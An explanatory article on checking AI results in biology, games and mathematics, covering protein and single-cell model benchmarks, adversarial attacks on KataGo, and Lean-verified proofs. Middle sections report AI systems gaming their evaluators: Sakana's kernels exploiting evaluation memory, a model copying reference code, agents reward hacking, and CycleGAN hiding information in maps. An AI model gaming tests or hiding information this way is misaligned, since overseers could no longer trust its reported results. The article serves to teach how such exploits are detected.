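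A high score is less reliable as a sign that a protein does fold. Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024), in *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, examined 18 isoforms, which are variants of a protein that a cell makes by assembling the same gene's message differently. One isoform of human myoglobin, a muscle protein that stores oxygen, lacks two of the usual helices. Their absence exposes a water-repelling patch that normally lies inside the protein, so the remainder probably cannot keep its shape. AlphaFold 2, ESMFold and OmegaFold all predicted that it would keep almost exactly the shape it has in the full protein. The researchers also found a public database entry in which AlphaFold 2 made the same kind of error for a myoglobin isoform, with a pLDDT of 94.3. The predictions are probably wrong, but the researchers had no laboratory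 measurements of the isoforms' shapes to confirm this.

Zhang and colleagues argue that ESM-2 stores statistics about which short stretches of sequence, or motifs, tend to pair up, rather than the physics of folding. To test this, they hid all of a protein except two 11-letter segments that touch in the folded protein, then revealed more letters to see when the model would predict the contact again. Revealing the letters next to the segments worked about three times as well as revealing letters at random. If the model had needed to recognise the whole protein, letters from elsewhere should have helped about as much. For segments close together in the chain, about 16 extra letters on each side were enough to recover half of the contacts. In one starch-binding protein, the model missed the contact with 13 extra letters on each side and recovered it completely with 14.

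The team also estimated how much storage such statistics would take. They assumed about 20,000 protein families, 256 positions per protein, four contacts per position and 400 possible amino acid pairs. Counting each contact once, that comes to about 4 billion numbers. ESM-2 models improve little beyond 3 billion parameters, but the match is rough because the estimate depends on the assumed number of contacts. Stronger evidence is that ESM-2 predicts a protein better when its training data contained more of the protein's relatives, which should make no difference to a model that works from physics. Zhang and colleagues accept that the model may also have learned some whole folds.

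Stored statistics can still give correct structures for most natural proteins. Like the shortcuts in X-ray models, they fail on unusual cases that are rare in ordinary test sets. On one test protein, ESM-2's perplexity was 16.6, close to the 20 expected from random guessing, and ESMFold's accuracy was 0.64 against AlphaFold 2's 0.93. The high perplexity was a warning sign there, but AlphaFold 2's confidence score gave no warning in the myoglobin case.

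### What Evo 2 can do with DNA

Genome language models apply the same idea to DNA, which has four letters. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on about 9 trillion letters of DNA from organisms across the tree of life. Evo 2 was trained only to predict the next letter. According to the review *Foundation models in plant molecular biology*, the largest version has 40 billion parameters and can process a million letters at once.

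Its best-known ability is judging mutations. A researcher gives the model a normal sequence and a mutated one, then compares the probabilities:

score = log *p*(mutated sequence) − log *p*(normal sequence)

If the model assigns the mutated sequence a probability a thousand times lower than the original's, the score is −6.9. A very negative score means that the mutation makes the DNA less like anything evolution has kept, and such mutations are often harmful. The method doesn't require examples of harmful mutations. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, points out that Evo 2 was not trained on human genetic variation, so it cannot simply have memorised which variants are common in healthy people.

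Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code*, the developers' announcement, reported more than 90% accuracy at separating harmless from potentially harmful mutations in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer. That accuracy should be compared with simpler methods. If 80% of the mutations in a test are harmless, answering "harmless" every time is 80% accurate. A stronger baseline is a conservation score, which measures how little a position has changed between species and doesn't require a language model.

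Goodfire also describes lightweight classifiers that use Evo 2's internal numbers. One labelled exons, the parts of a gene that cells keep in the final RNA message, quite well. As with race in chest X-rays, this shows that someone can extract the information, but it doesn't show that Evo 2 relies on it when predicting DNA.

Evo 2 can also write new DNA, but the early evidence for this ability was weaker. *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet*, a sceptical article from 2025, objected that nobody had made any of Evo 2's generated genomes in a laboratory to see whether they worked. Researchers had mostly used software to check that the sequences had the same statistics as real genomes. The model could also score well on many of the tests by reproducing sequences closely related to its training data. A reviewer of the Evo 2 preprint asked whether the species in some of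 the results were typical, and whether any species had failed to fit the pattern.

Work on single genes went further, producing new genes that worked in laboratory tests. In bacteria, genes with related jobs often sit next to each other. *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model* describes how researchers used this by giving an earlier Evo model the DNA around a known gene and having it write a new gene to fit. They first had it complete well-known genes from partial sequences, which is close to recall. BioNews reports that Evo 2's developers withheld some data from training because of fears that genome design could be misused.

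### Features that human annotations lack

If a model encodes biology that people have not recorded, researchers might find it by examining the model's internal workings. They commonly use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's internal numbers as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) applied this method to ESM-2 and found up to 2,548 interpretable features per layer, which matched up to 143 known concepts, such as binding sites.

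The interesting cases are mismatches between a feature's responses and the database labels. One feature responded to the Nudix box, a known motif in a group of enzymes, and also responded strongly in a protein whose entry in the Swiss-Prot database did not list the motif. Simon and Zou found the motif listed for that protein in a second database, InterPro, so the feature's response had revealed a real gap in Swiss-Prot but the missing information was already known.

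Gaps like this are common because annotation takes a lot of work. According to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, the main database of short motifs in complex organisms had only about 350 entries in 2025. A feature that matches nothing in a database could be new biology, a known pattern that nobody has entered, or noise.

*Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction*, a September 2026 study of nanobodies (small antibody fragments), came closer to finding new biology. Some of the model's features associated with heat resistance picked out amino acids already known to matter, and others picked out ones that nobody had characterised. The researchers call the second group candidates. To confirm one, a laboratory would have to replace that amino acid and measure whether the nanobody unfolds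 at a lower temperature. Experts still had to interpret each feature by hand.

Large feature counts are easy to misread. Biohub's *ESMC Interpretability and the ESM Atlas* reports 16,384 features in ESMC, a newer ESM model. But the released autoencoder's name gives that number as the size of its codebook, the list of features it can use, so it is a setting the developers chose rather than a count of biological concepts. Gujral, who studies protein models at MIT, told MIT CSAIL that people could learn new biology from the models' internals "at some point when the models get a lot more powerful".

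### Single-cell models against simple arithmetic

The evidence is much weaker for models of whole cells. Every cell uses some genes heavily and others hardly at all, and laboratories can measure this pattern, called gene expression, one cell at a time. Developers trained Geneformer and scGPT on such measurements from millions of cells, hoping the models would learn how genes affect each other and could then predict what happens when someone changes a gene's activity.

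Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested seven deep-learning models, including these two. They used an experiment in which scientists had boosted 100 genes one at a time and 124 pairs of genes together. The models trained on all the single changes and half of the pairs, then predicted the other half. The main baseline just adds the two single effects:

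prediction for A and B together = result for A + result for B − result for unchanged cells

If a gene's activity (on a logarithmic scale) is 5 in unchanged cells, 6 after boosting A and 7 after boosting B, the baseline adds the two increases and predicts 8 after boosting both. It uses no training data on pairs. All seven models had substantially larger errors than this baseline.

Adding up separate effects cannot predict interactions, where the joint effect differs from the sum, so a deep model should have an advantage here. The researchers found 5,035 interactions among 124,000 possible ones. None of the models detected them better than a baseline that always predicts the same result as in unaltered cells. For most genes, several models' predictions hardly changed, whichever genes the scientists had boosted.

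Some of the developers had also said that their models could predict the effect of changing a gene that was absent from the perturbation data. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues compared these predictions with the average result over all the genes in the training set, and with the predictions of a simple linear model. No deep model consistently beat either one. Earlier tests had used baselines that were easier to beat. For example, the linear model in scGPT's original tests seems to have been set up to predict no change for any new gene.

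The benchmark used only four datasets, all from cancer cell lines, and the team did not remove experiments in which the intended gene change may have failed. But they asked the models' developers to check their code, and others have found much the same. *Systema* reports that simple averages performed about as well as established methods on data from ten experiments. In *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms*, Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) beat the leading deep models with a simple method. In July 2026, *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* extended the comparison to a related task, predicting how a new group of cells responds to a known stimulus.

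The problem extends beyond gene changes. *Zero-shot evaluation reveals limitations of single-cell foundation models* (Kedzierska et al., 2025) tested Geneformer and scGPT without further training, which is the fairest test of what the original training taught them. Neither consistently beat simpler methods, and scGPT predicted hidden gene activity no better than an average did. Both models had strong reported results after extra training on particular tasks, but that training can hide how little the original model contributed.

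Some evidence does favour single-cell models. *A unified framework enables accessible deployment and comprehensive benchmarking* found that many of them help when researchers have only one labelled cell of each type. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* cites newer benchmarks in which the models predict gene changes better on certain metrics, and concludes that "the jury is still out".

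### Why a laboratory result also needs a baseline

In *Current opinions on large cellular models*, one of Geneformer's developers describes using the model, without extra training, to find a previously unknown gene regulator in heart muscle cells. After training on limited patient data, the model also suggested treatment targets for a heart muscle disease. Tests on cells confirmed both findings. These results are compatible with the failed benchmarks, because a model can be worse than an average at predicting thousands of genes and still put a few good candidates at the top of a list. But a simple ranking might have put the same candidates there, and finding out would require testing both lists in a laboratory.

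The same applies to protein design, where the laboratory results are strongest. In May 2026, Biohub announced ESMFold2, a structure predictor built on the language model ESMC, and used it to design proteins that attach to five targets important in cancer and immunology. In laboratory tests, 36–88% of the small designs attached to their targets, as did 15–29% of those based on antibodies. The designs had little similarity to sequences in public databases, so the system is unlikely to have recalled them. ESMFold2's developers intended it for design, but ESMC had learned only to predict amino acids. Measuring how much ESMC contributed would require laboratory tests of designs from an otherwise identical system without it.

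## Systems that optimise a score: superhuman play, unexplained designs and exploited tests

A protein language model learns from sequences that evolution has already tested. Other specialised systems, which have no such record, try out moves, circuits or computer programs, score each attempt, and do more of whatever scored well. This method has produced chess ideas that were new to world champions. It has also produced software that scored highly by getting round the test, and the score alone does not show which has happened.

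### Why search finds both inventions and faults

A score defines a good result but not how to achieve it. An engineer who wants a faster program usually starts from techniques she knows and tries a few dozen variations. An automatic search can try millions, including many that an engineer would dismiss as absurd, some of which work.

But the search maximises the measured score, which can differ from what people want:

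measured score = true value + error of the evaluation

Suppose the best possible program runs twice as fast as the current one, but one candidate program in 100,000 triggers a fault in the timer and appears to run 50 times as fast. An engineer who tries 100 candidates has a 0.1% chance of hitting the fault. A search through a million will hit it about ten times, and each of those candidates will rank above every real improvement. A longer search is therefore more likely to find the best real program, but also more likely to rank a program that triggers the fault above it.

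*EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for coding agents, describes reward hacking as coming "at the expense of the designer's intent". But designers rarely write down everything they intend, so someone often has to decide afterwards whether a surprising solution is a hack or an invention.

### Move 37 and AlphaZero's chess concepts

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid to surround territory. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game astonished Lee and the commentators. AlphaGo's network, trained partly on human games, estimated the chance of a human playing that move at about one in 10,000. Players still cite the move as an idea that people had missed.

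AlphaZero, DeepMind's later program, learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A tree search uses these numbers to explore possible continuations. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found that many human chess concepts had nevertheless formed in the network during training. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for concepts that people did not have and tested whether people could learn them.

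They started from AlphaZero's plans. For a given position, the tree search produces a best line of play and several worse ones. Every position along a line produces a list of numbers, *z*, inside the network. The researchers looked for a list of weights, *v*, whose weighted sum was higher along the better line at every step *t*:

*v* · *z*(better line, *t*) > *v* · *z*(worse line, *t*)

For example, if *v* stood for how active a player's pieces are, the sum would be higher in the line that brought the pieces to better squares. For plans that work by avoiding something, the researchers reversed the inequality. Many lists of weights can satisfy these conditions, so they picked the one with the smallest total size, which sets most weights to zero. They also compared the best line with worse lines that branched off at later moves, to filter out accidental differences.

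Most of the results were useless or already known, and the team used two filters to remove them. One tested whether a concept could be taught to an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. The researchers trained the early version on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. As a control, they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped much less. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

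The other filter tested for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each *v* from patterns in AlphaZero's games, and then from patterns in grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns gave a closer fit, however many patterns they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, so fewer than 2% of the original candidates passed both filters. The novelty test depends on its sample of human games and on how AlphaZero's own network represents them, so a concept can pass even if some players already know it.

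Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then took part in a three-stage experiment. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept at each stage. They first chose moves without help. Next they studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's calculations, with no names or verbal explanations for the concepts. Finally they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts.

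| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

One of the concepts involves an unusual queen sacrifice. The grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to g5, which provokes Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreats it to e3. A few moves later White gives up the queen, worth nine points in the usual count, for a knight and a bishop, worth six together. White stands better because the pawn's move to h6 has left Black's king exposed, and without that move White would have a losing position. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards. Schut and colleagues admit that it is hard to put into words what the puzzles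 have in common.

The improvement is encouraging, but the study is small. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but that standard error looks too small. If each concept counts as one observation, these results, with a net gain of 11 puzzles, imply a standard error of at least 0.32. The average gain is then at most 2.7 times its standard error, rather than about seven times as the reported figures imply.

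The study also had no control for the grandmasters like the one used for the early version of AlphaZero. The grandmasters may simply have learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but think players of this standard already look for them. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, which is a reasonable standard only because AlphaZero's results prove its strength at chess.

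Professional Go players have had much longer to learn from machines. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured what they call strategic tension, which is high when the fate of one part of the board depends on many others. They used KataGo, an open-source Go program, to estimate who would end up owning each point, then added a stone at random and recorded which estimates shifted together. In professional games, tension was fairly level from 1980 to 2007, then rose, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and settled above its old level. Since 2016 it has been close to that of Leela Zero, another strong program.

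The rise began eight years before AlphaGo's victory, so AlphaGo cannot be the whole cause, although earlier Go programs were improving at that time. The measure also depends on KataGo's estimates, though the researchers cross-checked them against Leela Zero's. But if professionals did learn this style from machines, they have kept using it in serious games against each other, which is a harder test than matching a program's answers to puzzles.

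### The circular groups that Go programs misjudge

Thousands of won games are good evidence of a Go program's average strength, but they don't rule out a serious weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by self-play, much as AlphaZero did. The attacking program played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of each game. It could query KataGo's network about any position but could not see the weights.

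The first attack tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. This worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo did no search. The researchers blocked it with a rule about when KataGo could pass, then trained a new attacker.

The new attacker found a weakness in how KataGo judges captures. In Go, connected stones form a group, and the opponent captures the group by filling the last empty point next to it. The attacker led KataGo to build a large group that closed into a ring, then surrounded and captured it. The table shows the attacker's results against KataGo without the passing rule. More "visits" mean a deeper search before each move.

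| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than any human player. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The attacker's 72% win rate comes from only 50 games, so it could be off by about 12 percentage points either way, but the attacker clearly won more often than it lost.

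The attacker otherwise plays very poorly and loses to human amateurs. Its method is simple enough for people to copy. A Go expert on the team studied its games and then, without a computer's help, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server more than 90% of the time. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage with which a professional would almost never lose to anyone.

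KataGo's average strength did not reveal the problem, partly because the program trained by playing against itself. Both sides used the same network, so if it wrongly rated a ring as safe, neither side tried to capture the ring. The mistake then lost no games, and training did not correct it. Ordinary opponents rarely expose it either. If a vulnerable ring came up in one game in 10,000, losing every such game would lower KataGo's win rate by 0.01 percentage points, far too little to notice in ordinary match results.

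Ratings also rest on the assumption that a player who beats strong opponents will beat weak ones. Here amateurs beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals. Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, yet Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before them.

KataGo's estimates gave little warning of defeat. For most of a typical losing game, it estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture. AlphaFold 2's confidence score failed in a similar way on the shortened myoglobin, but in Go the capture soon showed that the estimate was wrong.

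### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the attack was under way. The original attacker's win rate fell steadily, and it won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network that used only 32 visits per move. After Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against updated networks, the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

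Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this repair and two others. In one, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. In the other, they built a strong Go program around a transformer, a design that can relate any two parts of the board directly. They did this because KataGo's developer had suggested that its convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points, had learned a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails for larger groups. They then trained an attacker against each repaired program.

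| Repair | Program's visits per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on circular positions, December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same with more positions, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

All four attackers still used circular groups. Their attacks differed in ways that hardly matter to a human defender, such as a longer ring or a smaller group inside it, but the repaired programs lost to each new variation. Another attacker beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 visits with an unrelated trick, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones.

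The repairs did make attacks harder. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary from the research institute FAR.AI, the attacker that won 65% of games against the December 2023 network won only 27% when KataGo searched 16 times as much. One attacker trained against the nine-round version won 81% of games at 512 search visits but 4% at 4,096. The transformer result rules out convolution as the sole cause, and Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play.

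A network that mixes the two designs looked more promising. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, report that it cut the estimated chance of a successful attack from 70% to 24%. However, they tested it on 24 games that Wang's team had already recorded and did not train a new attacker. Tseng and colleagues found that any fixed attack is easy to defend against, so the lower figure is weak evidence of general safety.

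The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024, so the tests do not show how well later versions would resist a new attack. In ordinary play, even the best human players still need a head start. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone advantage, as the Chinese news site 观察者网 (2026) reported in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI*. He won the deciding game by avoiding fights and securing territory. By contrast, the expert who used the circular attack had won while giving KataGo a nine-stone advantage.

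### Surprising behaviour in simulations and image translation

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, by Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI (2019), describes a simulated game of hide-and-seek. The hiders gained points while they were all out of sight, and the seekers gained points while they could see a hider. Players could move boxes and ramps or lock them in place, but they earned no points for doing so. Over many millions of games, the hiders learned to build shelters, the seekers then learned to climb in using ramps, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramps before the seekers could use them.

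The researchers had hoped for this kind of tool use, but they did not know that their simulator allowed "box surfing". A seeker would climb onto a box, grip it and ride it to the shelter to look down inside. This worked because the simulator let players push themselves along even when they were not standing on the ground. Some hiders exploited flaws in the simulated physics to force ramps out of the arena. The researchers could identify these tricks by watching the games, but not from the scores, which showed only which team was winning.

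An image translator exploited a less visible loophole. CycleGAN trains two networks together, for example one that turns aerial photographs into street maps and another that turns the maps back into photographs. Training rewards maps that look realistic and rewards the second network for recovering the original photograph. A street map leaves out most rooftop details, so the rebuilt photograph should have lacked them.

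*CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) describes two networks trained together, one to turn aerial photographs into maps and the other to rebuild the photographs from the maps. Their score depended on how realistic the maps looked and how closely the rebuilt photographs matched the originals. The researchers noticed that skylights reappeared in the right places on rebuilt roofs, although the maps showed only plain buildings. When they amplified faint variations in the maps, they found a pattern that encoded the missing details. The first network had learned to hide information in the map for the second to use. This satisfied both parts of the score because the pattern was too faint to make the map look unrealistic.

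### Circuits and chips that engineers cannot explain

In 1996, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used artificial evolution to design a circuit that could distinguish a slow electrical signal (1 kHz) from a fast one (10 kHz). He used a ten-by-ten block of cells on a chip that users can rewire by loading a string of bits. A computer started with 50 random strings, loaded each onto the chip and measured how well the resulting circuit distinguished the two signals. It then copied the better strings with random changes and repeated the process for several thousand generations.

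Digital circuits normally have a clock that keeps their parts in step. Thompson left it out so that evolution could use the chip's physical behaviour in ways that designers avoid. He expected something unconventional, and the evolved circuit worked almost perfectly. To find out which cells mattered, he held them at constant values and checked whether the circuit still worked. Most made no difference, but some were essential even though no wiring led from them to the output. They presumably affected the rest of the circuit through a physical effect that the wiring diagram does not show, such as an influence through the power supply.

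Sengupta, Karahan and colleagues at Princeton and elsewhere had a similar result with wireless chips in 2024. Designers usually build the metal structures that guide radio signals on a chip from familiar shapes. The team instead divided the area into small squares, each of which could be metal or empty. They trained a network to predict how a pattern of squares would affect a signal, which is much faster than a full physical simulation, and then searched for patterns with the properties they wanted.

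The researchers expected quicker design and a wider choice of shapes. The results looked like random blotches, and Sengupta said that people cannot really understand them, although they can work better than conventional designs. He also warned that the method has pitfalls that human designers still need to correct. A network's prediction can be wrong for an unfamiliar pattern, so a search for the highest predicted performance can favour designs whose performance the network overestimates.

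### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

The same risk is greater when a system can run code on the computer that grades it. In February 2025, Lange and colleagues at the Japanese company Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer. It used language models and an evolutionary search to write kernels, the small programs that do calculations on Nvidia's graphics chips. Faster kernels make AI models cheaper to train and run. Sakana reported kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as the standard versions in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, and released a collection that it described as verified.

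Outside users soon tried to reproduce the results. Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training* describes one user who measured a threefold slowdown. Lucas Beyer, an engineer at OpenAI, found a subtle error in Sakana's code. He added that Sakana had run its benchmark twice with very different results, which should have made the company suspicious.

Sakana then admitted that its system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code", according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). In some cases, the exploit let a kernel avoid the check for correct answers. Clark (2025), in the newsletter *Import AI 401*, still found some of the other results impressive, so the flaw may not explain every reported gain.

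*KernelBench v0.1*, the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's update to a benchmark for such kernels, describes how a test can go wrong in this way. A kernel that does nothing can pass, and look extremely fast, if the evaluator reads its answer from memory that still holds the correct one. Other kernels passed by calling existing library functions instead of doing the calculation themselves, or contained new code that the program never ran.

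Systems other than Sakana's have also exploited their tests. Reward hacking was common in *Kevin* (2025), a model trained to write kernels, according to its developers. The model sometimes copied the reference program it was supposed to improve on, until they added strict checks. The benchmark study *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* found that leading models also exploit the evaluation on realistic software-optimisation tasks, even when the problem is not impossible. The US standards agency NIST considers this a particularly acute problem for agents that can run code or use the internet, because these tools give them more ways round a test.

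### Changing the evaluator

Testers can tell an invention from an exploit by running the same solution under a different evaluator and checking whether the gain remains. For a kernel, this means running it on new inputs, with cleared memory and a separately written timer. A kernel that really calculates faster should keep most of its advantage, but one that relied on an answer left in memory will fail.

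*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* applies this idea on a large scale. Agents based on three leading models repeatedly improved code for graphics chips and other algorithms. The agents could see only an easily computed substitute score, while the researchers also scored the code on real tasks withheld from the agents. If the substitute score rises while performance on the real tasks stays level or falls, the apparent progress is an exploit.

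Chu and colleagues tested what CycleGAN was doing by adding noise to the generated maps, too faint to affect how a person would read them. The second network could then no longer recover the hidden details. If it had relied on the visible streets and buildings, the noise should have made little difference. Box surfing would fail a similar test in a real room, because a person standing on a crate cannot drag it across the floor by pulling on it.

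The radio chips passed a harder test, in which the Princeton team manufactured some of the designs and measured how they handled real signals. This evidence did not depend on the network that had guided the search. Engineers can measure a chip's output without understanding its blotchy pattern of metal, but measurements at a few frequencies and temperatures do not guarantee how it will behave at others.

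Thompson's circuit did separate the two signals, so it had not merely exploited the scoring. But it depended on the properties of one piece of silicon in one laboratory, so it would be useless to a manufacturer who needed thousands of identical copies. It worked less well when Thompson loaded the same design onto a different part of the chip, and it became unreliable outside the temperature range, about 10°C wide, in which it had evolved.

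The new evaluator must not share the old one's weakness. Someone who doubted KataGo's judgement of a circular group in 2022 might have checked it against Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo, which other teams had trained. Both programs have the same weakness, and people have since beaten both with the circular attack. Agreement between the programs would have looked like independent confirmation. Similarly, external validation can miss a shortcut that many hospitals share.

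A new evaluator also loses its value once the system trains against it. Each repaired KataGo did well against the attacks in its training, and only a newly trained attacker exposed its remaining weaknesses. Developers therefore need to keep some tests out of training, even if they use others to improve the system. In later work, Thompson used tests to improve his circuits. He evolved them on several chips at once, held at different temperatures, so that a design scored well only if it worked on all of them. This produced a circuit that no longer depended on a single chip.

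## Checking results without understanding how they were reached

Finding an answer can take far more work than checking it. Someone who looks for the factors of 8,051 by trying each prime in turn will fail 22 times before reaching 83. Checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. A laptop can multiply two 300-digit primes in well under a second, but no publicly known method can recover the primes from their product in a practical time.

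People can test some AI results even when nobody can explain how the system reached them. A computer can check a proof step by step, someone uninvolved can rerun an attack on a cipher, and a screening programme can count the cancers it missed.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … for numbers *s* above 1. Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2, which would tightly limit how irregularly the prime numbers are spread.

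On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude, written as 17 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. There was no paper to read because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). Reading the Lean code at one line per second, without stopping, would take more than six months.

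A formal proof is one that has been checked, in practice by a computer, down to the basic rules of logic (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). In Lean, a small program called the kernel does the checking. Suppose a proof states that every multiple of 4 is even and that 12 is a multiple of 4, then concludes that 12 is even. The kernel confirms that it has already accepted both statements, that the first has the form "every A is B", and that the second makes 12 an A. It then accepts the conclusion. The check doesn't depend on whether the step is clever or has a visible purpose, so the kernel can check an ugly proof as reliably as an elegant one.

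Eight days before the announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had listed four questions to ask about any AI-generated Lean proof, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Volunteers answered all four within a day, and the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct.

| What has to be true | Evidence for the Riemann proof |
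|---|---|
| The formal statement means what mathematicians mean | Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it |
| The code compiles | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
| The code proves that statement and no other | Two independent tools compared it with a separate copy of the statement |
| Every step is valid | Lean's kernel and several other checkers accepted the whole proof |

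The last check is surprisingly fast. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one checker processed the exported proof, a file of about 62 gigabytes, in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on a large computer, while another took just under 28 minutes. Sutherland also published the file and the commands, so anyone whose computer has enough memory can repeat the check.

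### What people still have to read

The kernel guarantees that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but only a person can confirm that this statement is the intended one. Buzzard's example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ when *a*, *b* and *c* are positive whole numbers and *n* is a whole number greater than 2. A natural way to write this in Lean is to let *a*, *b* and *c* be any natural numbers. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement in the code is false.

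That mistake would do little harm, because nobody could prove the false statement. A mistake that makes a theorem trivially true is more dangerous. For example, if someone accidentally restricted a theorem to natural numbers below zero, the kernel would accept a one-line proof of it, because no such numbers exist.

For the Riemann hypothesis, the statement takes up two lines. In ordinary notation, it says that for every complex number *s*:

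if ζ(*s*) = 0, and *s* is not −2, −4, −6, …, and *s* ≠ 1, then the real part of *s* is 1/2

The condition *s* ≠ 1 is needed because the zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere and so uses a placeholder there. A reader must also trust the definition of ζ. The condition and the definition both come from Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems that people have carefully checked. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll described this work in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), the year before the proof appeared, so nobody could have shaped the statement to suit the proof.

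The third thing to read is the list of axioms, the assumptions that a proof may use without proving them. A cheat could add the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and then "prove" it in one step. Lean can print every axiom that a theorem depends on, and here it printed the usual three. One lets a proof treat two statements as equal if each implies the other. Another lets it pick a member from any nonempty collection. The third lets it treat related objects as equal once they have been grouped together. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, got the same list in a separate check and also scanned all 175,187 files for anything that could introduce an unproved assumption.

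Few theorem statements are easy to read. The company Axiom announced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The meaning of its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest of them. He thinks the best evidence that the definitions are right is that the code proves the theorem. This is reasonable, since a wrong definition would probably make the theorem false and therefore unprovable, but it is a much weaker guarantee than the kernel provides for the proof.

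Sometimes the code proves something other than the paper's main theorem. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard counts about 290 results with code, and in around 38 of these the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a question in algebra that has been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the main result, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" on the paper could easily have assumed that it did.

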